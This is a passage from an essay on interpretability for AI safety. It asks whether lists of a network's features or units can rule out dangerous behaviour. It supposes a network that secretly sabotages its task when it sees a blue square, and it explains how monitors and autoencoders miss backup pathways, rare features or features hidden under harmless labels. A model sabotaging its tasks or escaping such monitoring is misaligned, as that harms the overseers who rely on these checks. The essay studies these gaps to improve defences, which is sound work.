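| Directions in activation space | The list is infinite; a layer's neurons are enough to specify every activation vector, but don't show which ones are dangerous |
| Sparse latent variables of the data | The list doesn't show what the network does with them |
| What a large enough network would give its own neuron | The list doesn't show how this network uses them |
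| Whatever changes behaviour in the right way when altered | We miss backup pathways if we alter one part at a time |
| Units of the network's own algorithm | We miss dangerous combinations if we ignore the connections |
| Items in the shortest description of the activation vectors | The permitted error hides activity that is rare or slight |

Backup pathways are a problem because a model might have two mechanisms that can each produce the same harmful output. Removing only one would leave the output unchanged, so a researcher who tested them separately would dismiss both. Removing both at once would reveal the danger, but a model with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs to test, and testing pairs wouldn't be enough if there were three or more pathways.

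The computational definition comes closest to providing a guarantee, because if the units and their connections reproduce everything the network does on every input, nothing is left over that could cause dangerous behaviour. But the list of units is not enough without the connections. For example, a network might sabotage its task whenever it sees a blue square. A complete list of the units in one layer could consist of two colours and two shapes, none of which looks dangerous, because the sabotage depends on a later connection that combines "blue" and "square". An equally complete list could consist of the four combinations of those colours and shapes, and it would include a unit we would call dangerous, "blue square", which leads directly to sabotage.

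A merely useful list gives much weaker assurance, because we can't tell from its successes what it leaves out. In the introduction to his 2025 podcast interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if combined with other techniques. A monitor that did this would catch, on average, about 81% of the occasions on which the model used a concept, but it would never catch a dangerous concept that was among the missing 10%.

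The missing concepts may also be a biased sample. Autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and dangerous features might be rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that autoencoders may also fail to separate features that always occur together. A dangerous feature could therefore be hidden in a latent with a harmless label. Nanda said in the interview that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give a guarantee.

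A pluralist can reply that different purposes call for different standards, and that a guarantee calls for a very strict one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a guarantee may require a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering does. But it doesn't require a unique decomposition. We could use either of two complete accounts of a model, one in terms of animals and the other in terms of their attributes, to show that nothing in the model leads to a certain behaviour, just as we can prove the same theorem in two coordinate systems. Of the three conditions for canonical units, the developer needs only completeness. This reply works, but by making it the pluralist concedes to the realist that whether an account is complete depends on the network and not on our purposes.

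It is also unclear whether anyone could meet this standard. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao argues for trying to understand networks fully, partly because a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if we know why it works now. Gao admits there is no watertight definition of full understanding. One commenter objected that answering even a single question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, which involves more detail than a person could take in.

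If the commenter is right, developers will have to rely on incomplete lists of features, and a pluralist can recommend using more than one. If two lists each missed 10% of a model's features independently, only 1% would be missing from both. But two similar autoencoders would probably miss many of the same features, so it would be better to make the second list with a different kind of method, such as splitting the model's weights into components.
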